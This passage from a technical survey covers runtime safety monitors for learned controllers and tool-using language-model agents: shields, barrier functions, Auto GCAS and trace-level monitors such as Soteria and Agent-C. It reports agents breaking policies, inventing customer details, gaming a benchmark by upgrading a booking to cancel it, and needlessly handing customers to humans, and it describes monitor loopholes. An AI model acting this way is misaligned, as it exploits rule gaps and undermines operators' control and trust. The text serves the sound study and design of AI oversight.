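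Many detectors measure how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images. Others use a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and raise an alarm when it rebuilds a new image badly. Most detectors were designed for networks that classify whole images, and few exist for the harder task of locating objects within them.

Whether an input is familiar does not determine whether it is safe. If somebody paints the workbench green, the cart's camera network may still estimate the distance correctly. A general-purpose robot meets new objects and tasks all the time, and *SAFE* (2025) calls it "overly restrictive" to treat every unseen situation as a failure. Conversely, worn brakes can make the cart unsafe even when its camera shows a familiar, dry-looking track.

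Test results show only a weak link between unfamiliar inputs and task failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five detectors of unfamiliar inputs on π0.5, which completed only about 40% of its tasks in that test. The detectors' balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left unflagged, ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

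*SAFE* trains a detector on the robot model's internal signals from successful and failed runs, so that it learns to recognize failure rather than novelty. This requires examples of failure, and *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) argues that such detectors transfer poorly from one kind of disturbance to another. It proposes estimating task progress from the robot model's internal signals and monitoring that estimate.

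*OLED* (2026) describes FIPER, a monitor that combines how unfamiliar the image is with how uncertain the robot model is about its next actions. An unfamiliar green workbench would therefore matter less if the model's planned actions remained consistent, although consistent actions can still be wrong. FIPER needs only successful runs for calibration.

An unfamiliar image is mainly a reason to doubt the 0.5 m error limit for the cart's camera, because the calibration runs may no longer represent current conditions. The mechanism could then switch from the camera to the laser sensor, which has a guaranteed error limit of 0.3 m, even if nothing dangerous is in view.

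## Choosing what happens when an invariant is about to fail

When the cart's monitor finds that the network's next command could take the cart out of the safe set, the mechanism has to choose another command before the cycle ends. It can switch to a backup controller, remove the unsafe options from the network's choices, or adjust the network's command just enough to make it safe. Each method can keep the cart half a metre from the obstacle if the model is right. They differ in how early they act, how hard they brake and how much they restrict the network's commands.

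### Switching to a backup controller

Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple backup controller, and decision logic that chooses between them. For the cart, the decision logic applies the gap rule derived earlier. At 6 m/s, the network may issue any command while the gap is at least 6.86 m. If the gap is smaller, the backup controller brakes at 4 m/s².

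Engineers usually verify the backup controller thoroughly, but Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant that doesn't require this. In each cycle, the mechanism simulates the network's command for one step, followed by a plan from the backup controller. It accepts the command only if the whole path stays within the limits and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as standing still. Otherwise, the machine follows the last plan that passed this check. Even a neural network could propose the backup plans, because the machine never carries out an unchecked one. However, the mechanism has to run a simulation in every cycle, and its predictions become less reliable as the plan gets longer.

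### Handing control back

Suppose the cart is moving at 6 m/s when the obstacle comes into view at 8.0 m, and the network always commands a constant speed. After 0.2 s the gap is 6.8 m, so the backup controller brakes. At 0.4 s the cart has slowed to 5.2 m/s and the gap is 5.68 m, slightly more than the 5.50 m the rule requires at that speed. If the mechanism returns control to the network as soon as the rule allows, the braking stops, and the backup controller has to brake again at 0.6 s.

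The cart stays safe, but it jerks. This rapid alternation, which engineers call chatter, can wear out brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition is met. If the latch releases only when the gap is 1 m larger than the gap rule requires, the cart brakes until 1.2 s and slows to 2 m/s. If the latch releases only after the cart stops, it comes to rest 2.3 m from the obstacle.

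The engineer also has to decide whether the network should get control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and then hand back control, from reversionary controllers, which finish the task with lower performance. Handing back control makes sense if the cause was brief, such as glare on the camera. A network with a permanent fault will probably make the same mistake again, so some designs require a person to supervise a reset before the network regains control.

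### Shielding a learner

A shield removes unsafe actions from a controller's choices. Shields are most common in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and would otherwise have to take unsafe actions to learn to avoid them. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) explains that a program can compute a shield from a safety requirement and a finite model of the environment. The program treats the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation and the controller tries to prevent one.

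Take a robot that must move one cell up, down, left or right each turn on this grid:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A | B (oily floor) | C (open pit) |
| Bottom | D | E | F |

The robot must never enter C. Whenever it tries to leave B, it may slide into C instead, and the environment decides whether it does. The program works backwards from the violation:

1. C is lost, because the robot has fallen into the pit.
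2. B is lost too, because the environment can make the robot slide whatever it does.
3. Every other cell has at least one move to a cell that is not lost. For example, the robot can go from A to D. The calculation therefore ends.

The shield forbids every move into a lost cell: right from A, up from E and up from F. It allows every other move, so it restricts the robot no more than is necessary to meet the requirement. B is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, like the cart moving at 6 m/s when it is 3 m from the obstacle. If a wall separated A from D, the only move from A would lead into B, so A would also be lost and the robot could not safely start there.

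A shield can block unsafe actions before the learner chooses, or let it choose and then replace an unsafe choice. Both kinds are computed from a game against a worst-case environment, which can make them too cautious. If the robot slides only once in a hundred crossings, the engineer may prefer a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if the chance of staying safe is above a threshold. With a threshold of 98%, the robot may cross B. But the threshold applies to each decision separately, so a robot that crosses B a hundred times has a 63% chance of falling into the pit.

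Shields also need a model that includes everything relevant to safety, and the number of states grows quickly. Könighofer and colleagues avoid storing the answer for every state by analysing only the next few steps while the machine carries out its current action. That analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits a machine that can wait, but not a cart moving at 6 m/s.

Researchers wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games, and the resulting shields produced the safest learned players then available. Shields can also improve a learner's score when safe behaviour helps with the task.

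### Learners that come to rely on the protection

A learner may learn to treat the shield as part of its environment. Suppose the cart's network trains behind an automatic brake and is rewarded for speed. It is not penalized for driving straight at the obstacle, because the brake always stops the cart in time. Könighofer and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only while the shield is in use. If someone removes it after training, the network may drive the cart into the workbench.

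Keeping the shield in service solves only part of this problem. The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, so a wet track or worn brakes could make an emergency stop fail. A network that needs an emergency stop on every trip takes this risk far more often than one that slows down by itself.

The engineer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes. The right size is hard to choose, because a network penalized too heavily may not approach the workbench at all. Könighofer and colleagues describe another method that records each corrected action and replays the situation to the network so that it learns faster what to avoid. Tests in a simulator with the shield turned off would show whether either method has worked. Hobbs and colleagues regard the best way to include such protection in training as an open research question.

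### Filtering with a barrier function

A barrier-function filter changes the command gradually. For the cart, it uses the barrier function from the section on proofs, which is the margin to the edge of the safe set:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/8 − 0.5

At acceleration *a*, this margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *va*/4. The filter lets it shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller. A simple rule is that *h* may fall no faster than *h* per second, so a margin of 3 m may shrink at up to 3 m/s and a margin of 1 m at up to 1 m/s. Rearranging −*v* − *va*/4 ≥ −*h* gives the permitted acceleration while the cart is moving:

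*a* ≤ 4(*h*/*v* − 1)

If the network's command is within this limit, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes the limit, which is the closest permitted command. At 8.0 m and 6 m/s, *h* is 3 m, so the cart has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. When *h* reaches zero, the limit is −4 m/s², the hardest the brakes can deliver, so the filter never commands harder braking than the cart can achieve.

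The function has to include the stopping distance. If it were only *d* − 0.5, the margin would shrink at the cart's current speed whatever the network commanded, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. For a machine with several controls, such as steering and brakes, a small optimisation program finds the permitted combination closest to the one the network proposed.

The three methods give different results at 6 m/s. The shield in this table chooses among full acceleration (2 m/s²), constant speed and full braking (−4 m/s²), and permits an action if the cart will still be in the safe set one cycle later.

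| Gap (m) | Switching | Shield | Barrier-function filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | Any command | All three actions | Acceleration up to 0.7 m/s² |
| 8.0 | Any command | All three actions | Braking at 2 m/s² or more |
| 6.5 | Full braking | Constant speed or full braking | Braking at 3 m/s² or more |
| 6.0 | Full braking | Full braking | Braking at 3.3 m/s² or more |
| 5.0 | Full braking | Full braking | Full braking |

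The filter is gentler but intervenes much earlier than the gap rule. It stops the cart from holding 6 m/s once the gap falls below 11 m. In a crowded workshop, this could keep the cart permanently slow. Hsu and colleagues refer to the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot among people is so cautious that it barely moves.

The engineer can reduce this caution by letting the margin fall faster. If the engineer lets *h* fall at up to 2*h* per second, the cart can hold 6 m/s until the gap is 8 m. At up to 5*h* per second, it can hold that speed until the gap is 6.2 m, but it must then brake harder. A factor above 5 would be unsafe with the cart's 0.2 s cycle, because the margin could fall below zero between two commands.

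The cycle time causes another problem when the cart is stationary. At zero speed, *h* is not changing, so the filter's rule permits any acceleration, even if the margin is only 3 cm and one cycle of full acceleration would use up 6 cm. The engineer therefore also needs to check the state at the end of the cycle, as the shield does.

The Robotarium, a laboratory whose robots people can program over the internet, uses barrier-function filters to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking every visitor's code in advance would take too long. A filter suits this laboratory because it changes visitors' experiments as little as possible.

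### The time from detection to effect

The gap rule assumes that the brakes apply full force as soon as the mechanism commands them. On a real cart, the distance reading is slightly old when it reaches the monitor, the computer needs time to process it, and the brakes need time to build up force. Together, these delays must be shorter than the time left before the cart leaves the safe set.

Suppose the reading is 0.05 s old and the brakes take another 0.15 s to respond. In the worst case, the cart continues at full acceleration for 0.4 s instead of 0.2 s before it slows. The required gap at 6 m/s rises by almost 2 m to 8.84 m, as it did with the missed reading in the section on proofs. Engineers have to use the longest possible delay here, because an average would leave the cart unprotected whenever the computer was busy.

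Faster detection helps only if the rest of the response is fast too. The monitoring library described earlier took half a millisecond per reading, which is negligible compared with the time the brakes take, so better brakes or more frequent sensor readings would help more than a faster monitor.

### When the machine cannot simply stop

Braking to a standstill is a good response for the cart, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so engineers can use a repeating path instead. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a fixed-wing aircraft circling in clear airspace and a spacecraft coasting around another on an ellipse. The mechanism then has to ensure that the machine can always reach such a path. Circling only gains time for someone to find a lasting solution, because the aircraft still needs enough fuel to land afterwards.

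Two invariants can also require opposite responses. Suppose the cart carries an unsecured load that slides off if the cart brakes harder than 3 m/s². At 6 m/s and a gap of 6 m, the barrier-function filter requires braking of at least 3.3 m/s², so no command satisfies both limits. The engineer can prevent this conflict by designing for the gentler braking. The gap rule then requires 8.57 m instead of 6.86 m, as calculated earlier, and the filter's barrier function would also need to use the longer stopping distance.

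Some conflicts remain because circumstances change, for example when a person steps onto the track. The mechanism then needs an order of priority, such as protecting people before the load. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design with a separate monitor and response for each danger, which deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. The aircraft might cross a geofence when it pulls up to avoid the ground. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the geofence, but it costs much more to develop.

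### The record of Auto GCAS

The best operational evidence for switching comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved the unconscious F-16 pilot described in the first section. It protects aircraft from human pilots' mistakes. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

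The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain and takes over when the path, plus a safety buffer, would touch the ground. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

Auto GCAS's developers ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The recovery itself could kill a pilot. For example, if a faulty navigation unit reported that the aircraft was upside down, the system would roll it over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its own inputs and does not act if a supporting system has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up would be dangerous or disruptive.

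The second requirement exists because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do this, and they would then lose all its protection. A 1995 study tested how late the system should act by having pilots dive towards the ground and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed.

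Auto GCAS switches to its recovery manoeuvre late and pulls hard so that it doesn't interfere with pilots who fly low on purpose. A barrier-function filter would interfere with them, because it would start to lift the aircraft earlier and more gently. The manoeuvre also helped pilots trust the system, because they had learned to recover the same way.

Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the tests completed in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real ones, this result rules out a failure rate above about 0.2% with 95% confidence. On coverage, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

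By the latest count, Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave these figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which also reports that Israel will install the system. The count may leave out recent saves, because the same numbers appear on Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS*, which still describes installations planned for 2019 and 2020 as upcoming. The US Navy will also begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

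These saves show that automatic switching can work in service for more than a decade, but they are weaker evidence that it would work with AI pilots. An unconscious pilot usually wakes up and flies normally, while a faulty network might dive again as soon as it regained control. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Engineers would have to withhold both powers from a neural network, because an untrusted controller could use them to disable its own protection.

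### The Collins taxiing aircraft and ASTM F3269

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft systems company, applied runtime assurance to an aircraft that a neural network steers on the ground. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) describe the demonstration in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They surrounded the network with several different monitors and used formal methods to generate critical parts of the software. The system kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects.

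The task is similar to the one in the NASA runway study described earlier, but Collins concentrated on the architecture around the network. Using several different monitors also addresses the weakness of NASA's runway-edge rule, which relied on the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position. However, choosing a response is easy during taxiing because the aircraft can brake to a stop, so the demonstration provides little evidence about networks that control aircraft in flight.

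Collins based its architecture on ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for safely limiting the behaviour of functions that are too complex to verify in the usual way. ASTM International published the first edition in 2017 and the second, F3269-21, in 2021. The second edition, written mainly for unmanned aircraft, sets out the components of a runtime assurance system and gives requirements and recommended practices for them.

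Broadly, the developer must define the boundaries within which the aircraft is safe and show that the monitor and recovery functions cover the intended hazards. The trusted components must meet the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. The complex function does not have to meet that level on its own, which makes the standard useful for neural networks.

For the cart, this would mean developing the distance sensor's software, the gap monitor, the switch and the brake controller with a rigor that reflects how badly a collision could injure someone. The network could still change every week. The developer would also have to justify the 0.5 m limit and the braking rate, because the standard cannot supply them.

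Hobbs and colleagues explain that the standard's first edition was based on the Simplex architecture and that the second also allows for filters. The standard permits several recovery functions, such as one each for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. The developer must still decide what happens when two of them are needed at once.

Runtime assurance is not always worth this effort. It adds components that can fail, evidence to produce for certification and places for an attacker to interfere. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it when a simple controller would do the job, or when developers can verify the main controller exhaustively.

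### Letting the monitor use the AI's outputs

A trusted monitor normally ignores the AI's outputs, because an error in them could disable the protection. This leaves the monitor with less information. For example, a lidar can detect an object near a car without showing whether the object is in the car's lane, so a cautious monitor may brake for a vehicle parked at the side of the road.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves conditions under which a monitor can use some of the AI's outputs and keep its original guarantee. It builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that protects a car against obstacles its neural network misses. The lidar software in Perception Simplex is simple enough for engineers to prove that it detects any obstacle above a certain height, which depends on the distance. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the car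 can always stop in time. Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop.

In the new design, the monitor also uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

The proof depends on how errors can spread. The monitor protects against a failure to detect obstacles, so it may use an output only if that output neither affects obstacle detection nor depends on it. It can use the output of lane detection, but not the output of an earlier step that prepares images for obstacle detection, because one error in that step could make both the network and its monitor miss the same obstacle.

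Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, running each combination ten times. They forced the network to miss a stationary obstacle in the car's lane or a neighbouring one.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collision in all 10 runs | Finished 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, finished none | Finished 1 of 10 runs |
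| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, finished none | Finished 7 of 10 runs |

No system collided with the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The runs in the first column ended when the car stopped, so no protected car could finish them. When Synergistic Simplex finished a run, it took about 15 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone.

Before it overrides a command, the monitor can also send the AI the obstacle it has found and let it plan again. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car brakes. In a second simulator, replanning let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane that the AI had missed. Replanning worked only when the planner changed lanes early enough. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested communication in both directions together in one car.

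The guarantee holds only if obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car, the sensors work, and lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue, however, that a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger with any of these systems. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. For example, if every error has a 50% chance of passing from one stage to the next, the probability of a dangerous command is 50% with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no monitor.

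Joint failures may be more likely than the diagram of separate functions suggests. In the test, one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output depends directly on the other, but a dirty lens or unfamiliar lighting could make both wrong. An engineer who wants to use this design therefore needs both the proof and evidence that the two kinds of error rarely occur together.

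## Invariants for software agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as look up a booking, issue a refund, delete a file or run code. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, the surrounding software runs the tool, and the model receives the result before it chooses its next step. The trace is the sequence of tool calls with their inputs and results, and an invariant is a rule that this sequence must satisfy.

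An agent that uses tools is in some ways easier to monitor than the cart. The monitor reads the exact text that the tool will receive, so there is no sensor error. Unlike a rolling cart, a booking also stays the same until a call changes it, so refusing a forbidden call is often enough to prevent a violation. The harder problems are what the agent does after a refusal and what the list of calls leaves out.

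### A rule for cancelling a reservation

An airline allows its agent to cancel a reservation only if the customer has not yet flown any of the flights. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, turn this policy into a formula over the trace. For every call that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call that checks for flown flights, concerns the same reservation and returned "none flown". With the past operator "once", the rule for each reservation *r* is

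always (cancel *r* → once (check of *r* returned "none flown"))

The variable *r* is an extension to ordinary LTL, whose basic statements cannot compare the inputs of two calls. Without *r*, the invariant would allow the agent to cancel one reservation after a check on a different one.

| Calls so far | Proposed call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Look up RES123; check RES123: none flown | Cancel RES123 | Allowed |
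| Look up RES123 | Cancel RES123 | Blocked: no check |
| Check RES456: none flown | Cancel RES123 | Blocked: the check was on another reservation |
| Check RES123: one flight flown | Cancel RES123 | Blocked: the check failed |

The monitor provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace, leaves its result blank and searches the earlier entries for a matching check. In the second row, it blocks the call and returns an instruction to check for flown flights first. If the agent then runs the check, gets "none flown" and retries the cancellation, the monitor allows it. The search takes far less time than generating the call.

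The rule has no time limit, so a check made before take-off still satisfies it after the customer has landed. An engineer could add an expiry time or have the cancellation tool repeat the check.

As with the cart's braking deadline, blocking cannot enforce a rule that requires a later action, such as "after writing a file, read it back". The monitor can only report a violation at the end of the task.

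### Rules with a trigger, a condition and an action

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing safety rules for agents. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, one rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, makes the agent ask the user before it continues. Other actions stop the agent, run a fixed command or have the model reconsider its step. The conditions are short programs, such as one that looks for a deletion command in code the agent wants to run. Checking them took less than 3 milliseconds, compared with about 25 seconds for an average run of a coding agent.

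To test AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the others did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. With a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, including fire and electric shock. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the rules may work less well against risks that nobody has described.

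Policies about the order of tool calls seem to be harder for AgentSpec to enforce. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encoded airline and retail policies in AgentSpec's language and tested agents based on three open-weight models. The agents still broke a rule in 14% to 35% of ordinary tasks. These results come from the developers of a competing system, who wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves.

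### Steering the model towards a permitted call

That competing system, Agent-C, intervenes while the model is producing a call:

1. The model proposes a tool and its inputs.
2. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logic.
3. An SMT solver looks for a continuation of the trace that satisfies all the rules.
4. If one exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the trace would be a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards the call and has the model produce another.

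With an open-weight model, Agent-C can return to the start of the call and make the rejected choice less likely. Commercial providers do not give enough access for this, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again.

The rules can also refer to database facts that are not in the trace. In one test, a simulated customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for a purchase made with a credit card. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but tried to pay the PayPal account. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

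Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent obeyed every rule and the share in which it also completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Obeyed all rules, alone | Obeyed all rules, with Agent-C | Also completed the task, alone | Also completed the task, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
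| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, because Agent-C never lets through a call that would break a written rule. The agents also completed more tasks within the rules, which is more informative. In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated customer pursued a forbidden goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out that goal in five of them without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

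### Warning before a forbidden call

AgentSpec and Agent-C respond when the agent proposes a forbidden call. ProbGuard, which shares authors with AgentSpec, tries to warn earlier. It uses recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next.

Suppose that in past runs, a household robot with a full mug of water went to a laptop 20% of the time and poured the water over it in half of those cases. Once the mug is full, the risk of the robot pouring water on a laptop is then 10%. A monitor with a 5% threshold would warn as soon as the robot filled the mug, while there was still time to change the plan.

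Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation in driving tests, without false alarms. In household tasks it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of its tasks. Because about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, such warnings can supplement firm rules but not replace them. ProbGuard also needs recorded runs from the same kind of work, and the probabilities it learns from them may no longer be right if a developer replaces the agent's model.

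### Verifying a plan before the first call

An agent that has already made several calls may have no permitted way to finish its task. Soteria addresses this by checking the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. In a one-time set-up, a language model drafts formal rules from the written policy, and people correct them. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in all. This translation can introduce errors, and the researchers corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing their results.

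For each request, the agent's model writes a plan in a restricted programming language. The plan lists the tool calls and the conditions for choosing between them. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove three properties:

- Every call has valid inputs.
- The plan cannot get stuck halfway.
- Every path through the plan obeys the rules.

One example plan looks up a reservation, calculates the hours since booking and cancels if there are 24 or fewer. Dafny rejects it because no path checks for flown flights. The model receives the error and can try again, up to eight times. It can also build a plan from verified parts, such as a standard cancellation procedure. With these parts, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

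The agent may still depart from a verified plan, and some plans never fully pass verification. A monitor therefore checks every tool call against the rules, as in the cancellation example. If the monitor refuses a call, the agent can use the remaining steps of the plan to find a permitted way to continue.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and a command line. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule.

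| Model | Airline, alone | Airline, Soteria | Retail, alone | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, alone | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 | 60 | 20 | 35 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 62 | 34 | 46 | 2 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 70 | 32 | 56 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 | 88 | 47 | 90 | 12 | 19 |

No run with Soteria broke a written rule. Some of the improvement came from planning and had little to do with blocking. On retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 alone often collected everything it needed and then unnecessarily handed the customer to a human. A plan that named the next tool call corrected this.

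Adding the monitor to the verified plans also raised safe completions on the airline tasks, from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. Planning made customer-service tasks more expensive. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. But on Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### The verifier tax

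Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable result in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran 2,970 episodes of the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, some with an unprotected agent and others with a verifier that could send each call back for revision. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden calls, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The agents often reached the goal by breaking rules, for example by using customer details they had made up. With the verifier, the model also had to process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, and this increase is the "verifier tax".

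The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the percentage completed safely in brackets. The verifier in the last column had the airline's or shop's policy in its instructions.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | Verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 (0.0) | 23.3 (0.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 (0.0) | 21.5 (0.6) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 (0.7) | 25.3 (4.7) |
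| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 (2.6) | 5.5 (2.9) |

The study by Dantas and colleagues shows that refusals did little to help these agents succeed safely. Safe success was close to zero without a verifier, and the verifier did not lower it in any of the four settings. The figures therefore do not support the study's summary, which says that enforcement reduces the rate of safe success.

The 94% figure, for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, is also hard to reconcile with the outcomes, because nearly every completed task still involved a violation. The verifier and the later audit probably counted different things. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, and Sah and colleagues say such verifiers struggle to tell whether an identifier came from a tool or was invented. The audit used a fixed program to look for violations.

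Both models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and far weaker than current leading models. The software also accepted the agent's last proposal after three refusals in one turn, a loophole that no real system should have. This explains little of the result, because it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and counting those 28 as failures would have changed the outcome of only one.

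### How far Soteria answers this study

Soteria's results show that agents can complete tasks under firm enforcement. They do not isolate why these agents did better than those in the earlier study, because He and colleagues also used stronger models, different rules and a newer version of the benchmark. Even without protection, their agents completed 20% to 52% of the airline and retail tasks safely. The earlier study's near-zero rates were therefore probably due to its models and strict audit at least as much as to any general effect of blocking.

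Soteria also uses a program to track where data came from, as Sah and colleagues recommend. One of its rules requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent cannot invent it.

On longer tasks, Soteria increased safe completions but still reduced total completions by more than a third. Claude Opus 4.6 alone completed 30% of the Toolathlon tasks, 12% of them safely. With Soteria, it completed 19%, all safely. Soteria's advantage over simpler monitors is also uncertain. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts at planning, Soteria averaged 50.8% safe completions and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, AgentSpec let through about four violations per 50 tasks, while Soteria let through none.

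Perfect compliance also means compliance with only the written rules. In one run without protection, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class because the airline allows customers to cancel business-class reservations. It then cancelled the reservation without checking whether any of the flights had already been flown, and received full marks on the benchmark. Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the check was missing. But Soteria's formal eligibility rule requires only an earlier lookup that shows a business-class cabin. An agent that made the upgrade, looked up the reservation again and ran the check would satisfy both of Soteria's cancellation rules, although He and colleagues say that the policy does not permit this workaround.

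The trace can also leave out information that a rule needs. Soteria records tool calls but not the conversation, so its rules can require the agent to identify the customer but cannot check that the customer supplied the details. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor, ContrAgent, whose rules can also refer to text that the model received. An engineer could use it to require that a customer number appear in the customer's own messages. ContrAgent turns each rule into a finite automaton, like the monitors described earlier, and needs no language model to reach a verdict.

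### Blocking harmless calls

A rule can also block a harmless action. People who inspected the 333 programs that AgentSpec had flagged judged 58 of them harmless, about one in six. These included all 24 programs flagged for an unsafe way of unpacking stored data. With the rules in force, the household robot completed 54% of its safe tasks, down from 59%. If a user has to approve every flagged call, frequent false alarms may lead them to approve calls without reading them.

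Vague policies make this worse. Wang and colleagues asked o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, to turn the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results" into a rule. The rule banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

Soteria's two operating modes show the same trade-off. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the agent's plan omits the lookup. Strict mode, which He and colleagues intend for work where any departure from the plan is unacceptable, allows only the calls in the plan, so Soteria blocks the harmless lookup. Guided mode, which is used for most purposes, lets the agent leave the plan as long as it breaks no rule, so the lookup goes ahead.

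### The strength of the evidence

In their systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims about the safety of language-model agents using GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from "high" to "very low". Two claims received "moderate" and the other seven received "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the perfect compliance of AgentSpec and Agent-C, ProbGuard's early warnings and the verifier tax. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

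These grades apply to the measured figures, not to the logic of the monitors. A correct program that refuses every unchecked cancellation will do so in any setting, but nobody can predict from these tests how many tasks an agent will complete in a real airline's system.

One person did the review's original screening, and a repeated search found ten eligible studies that the first had missed. Soteria appeared too late for the review to include. Its tests cover more models and kinds of tasks than most of the earlier work, but they also use simulated customers and small sets of tasks, and no independent team has repeated them.

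### Isolation from the internet

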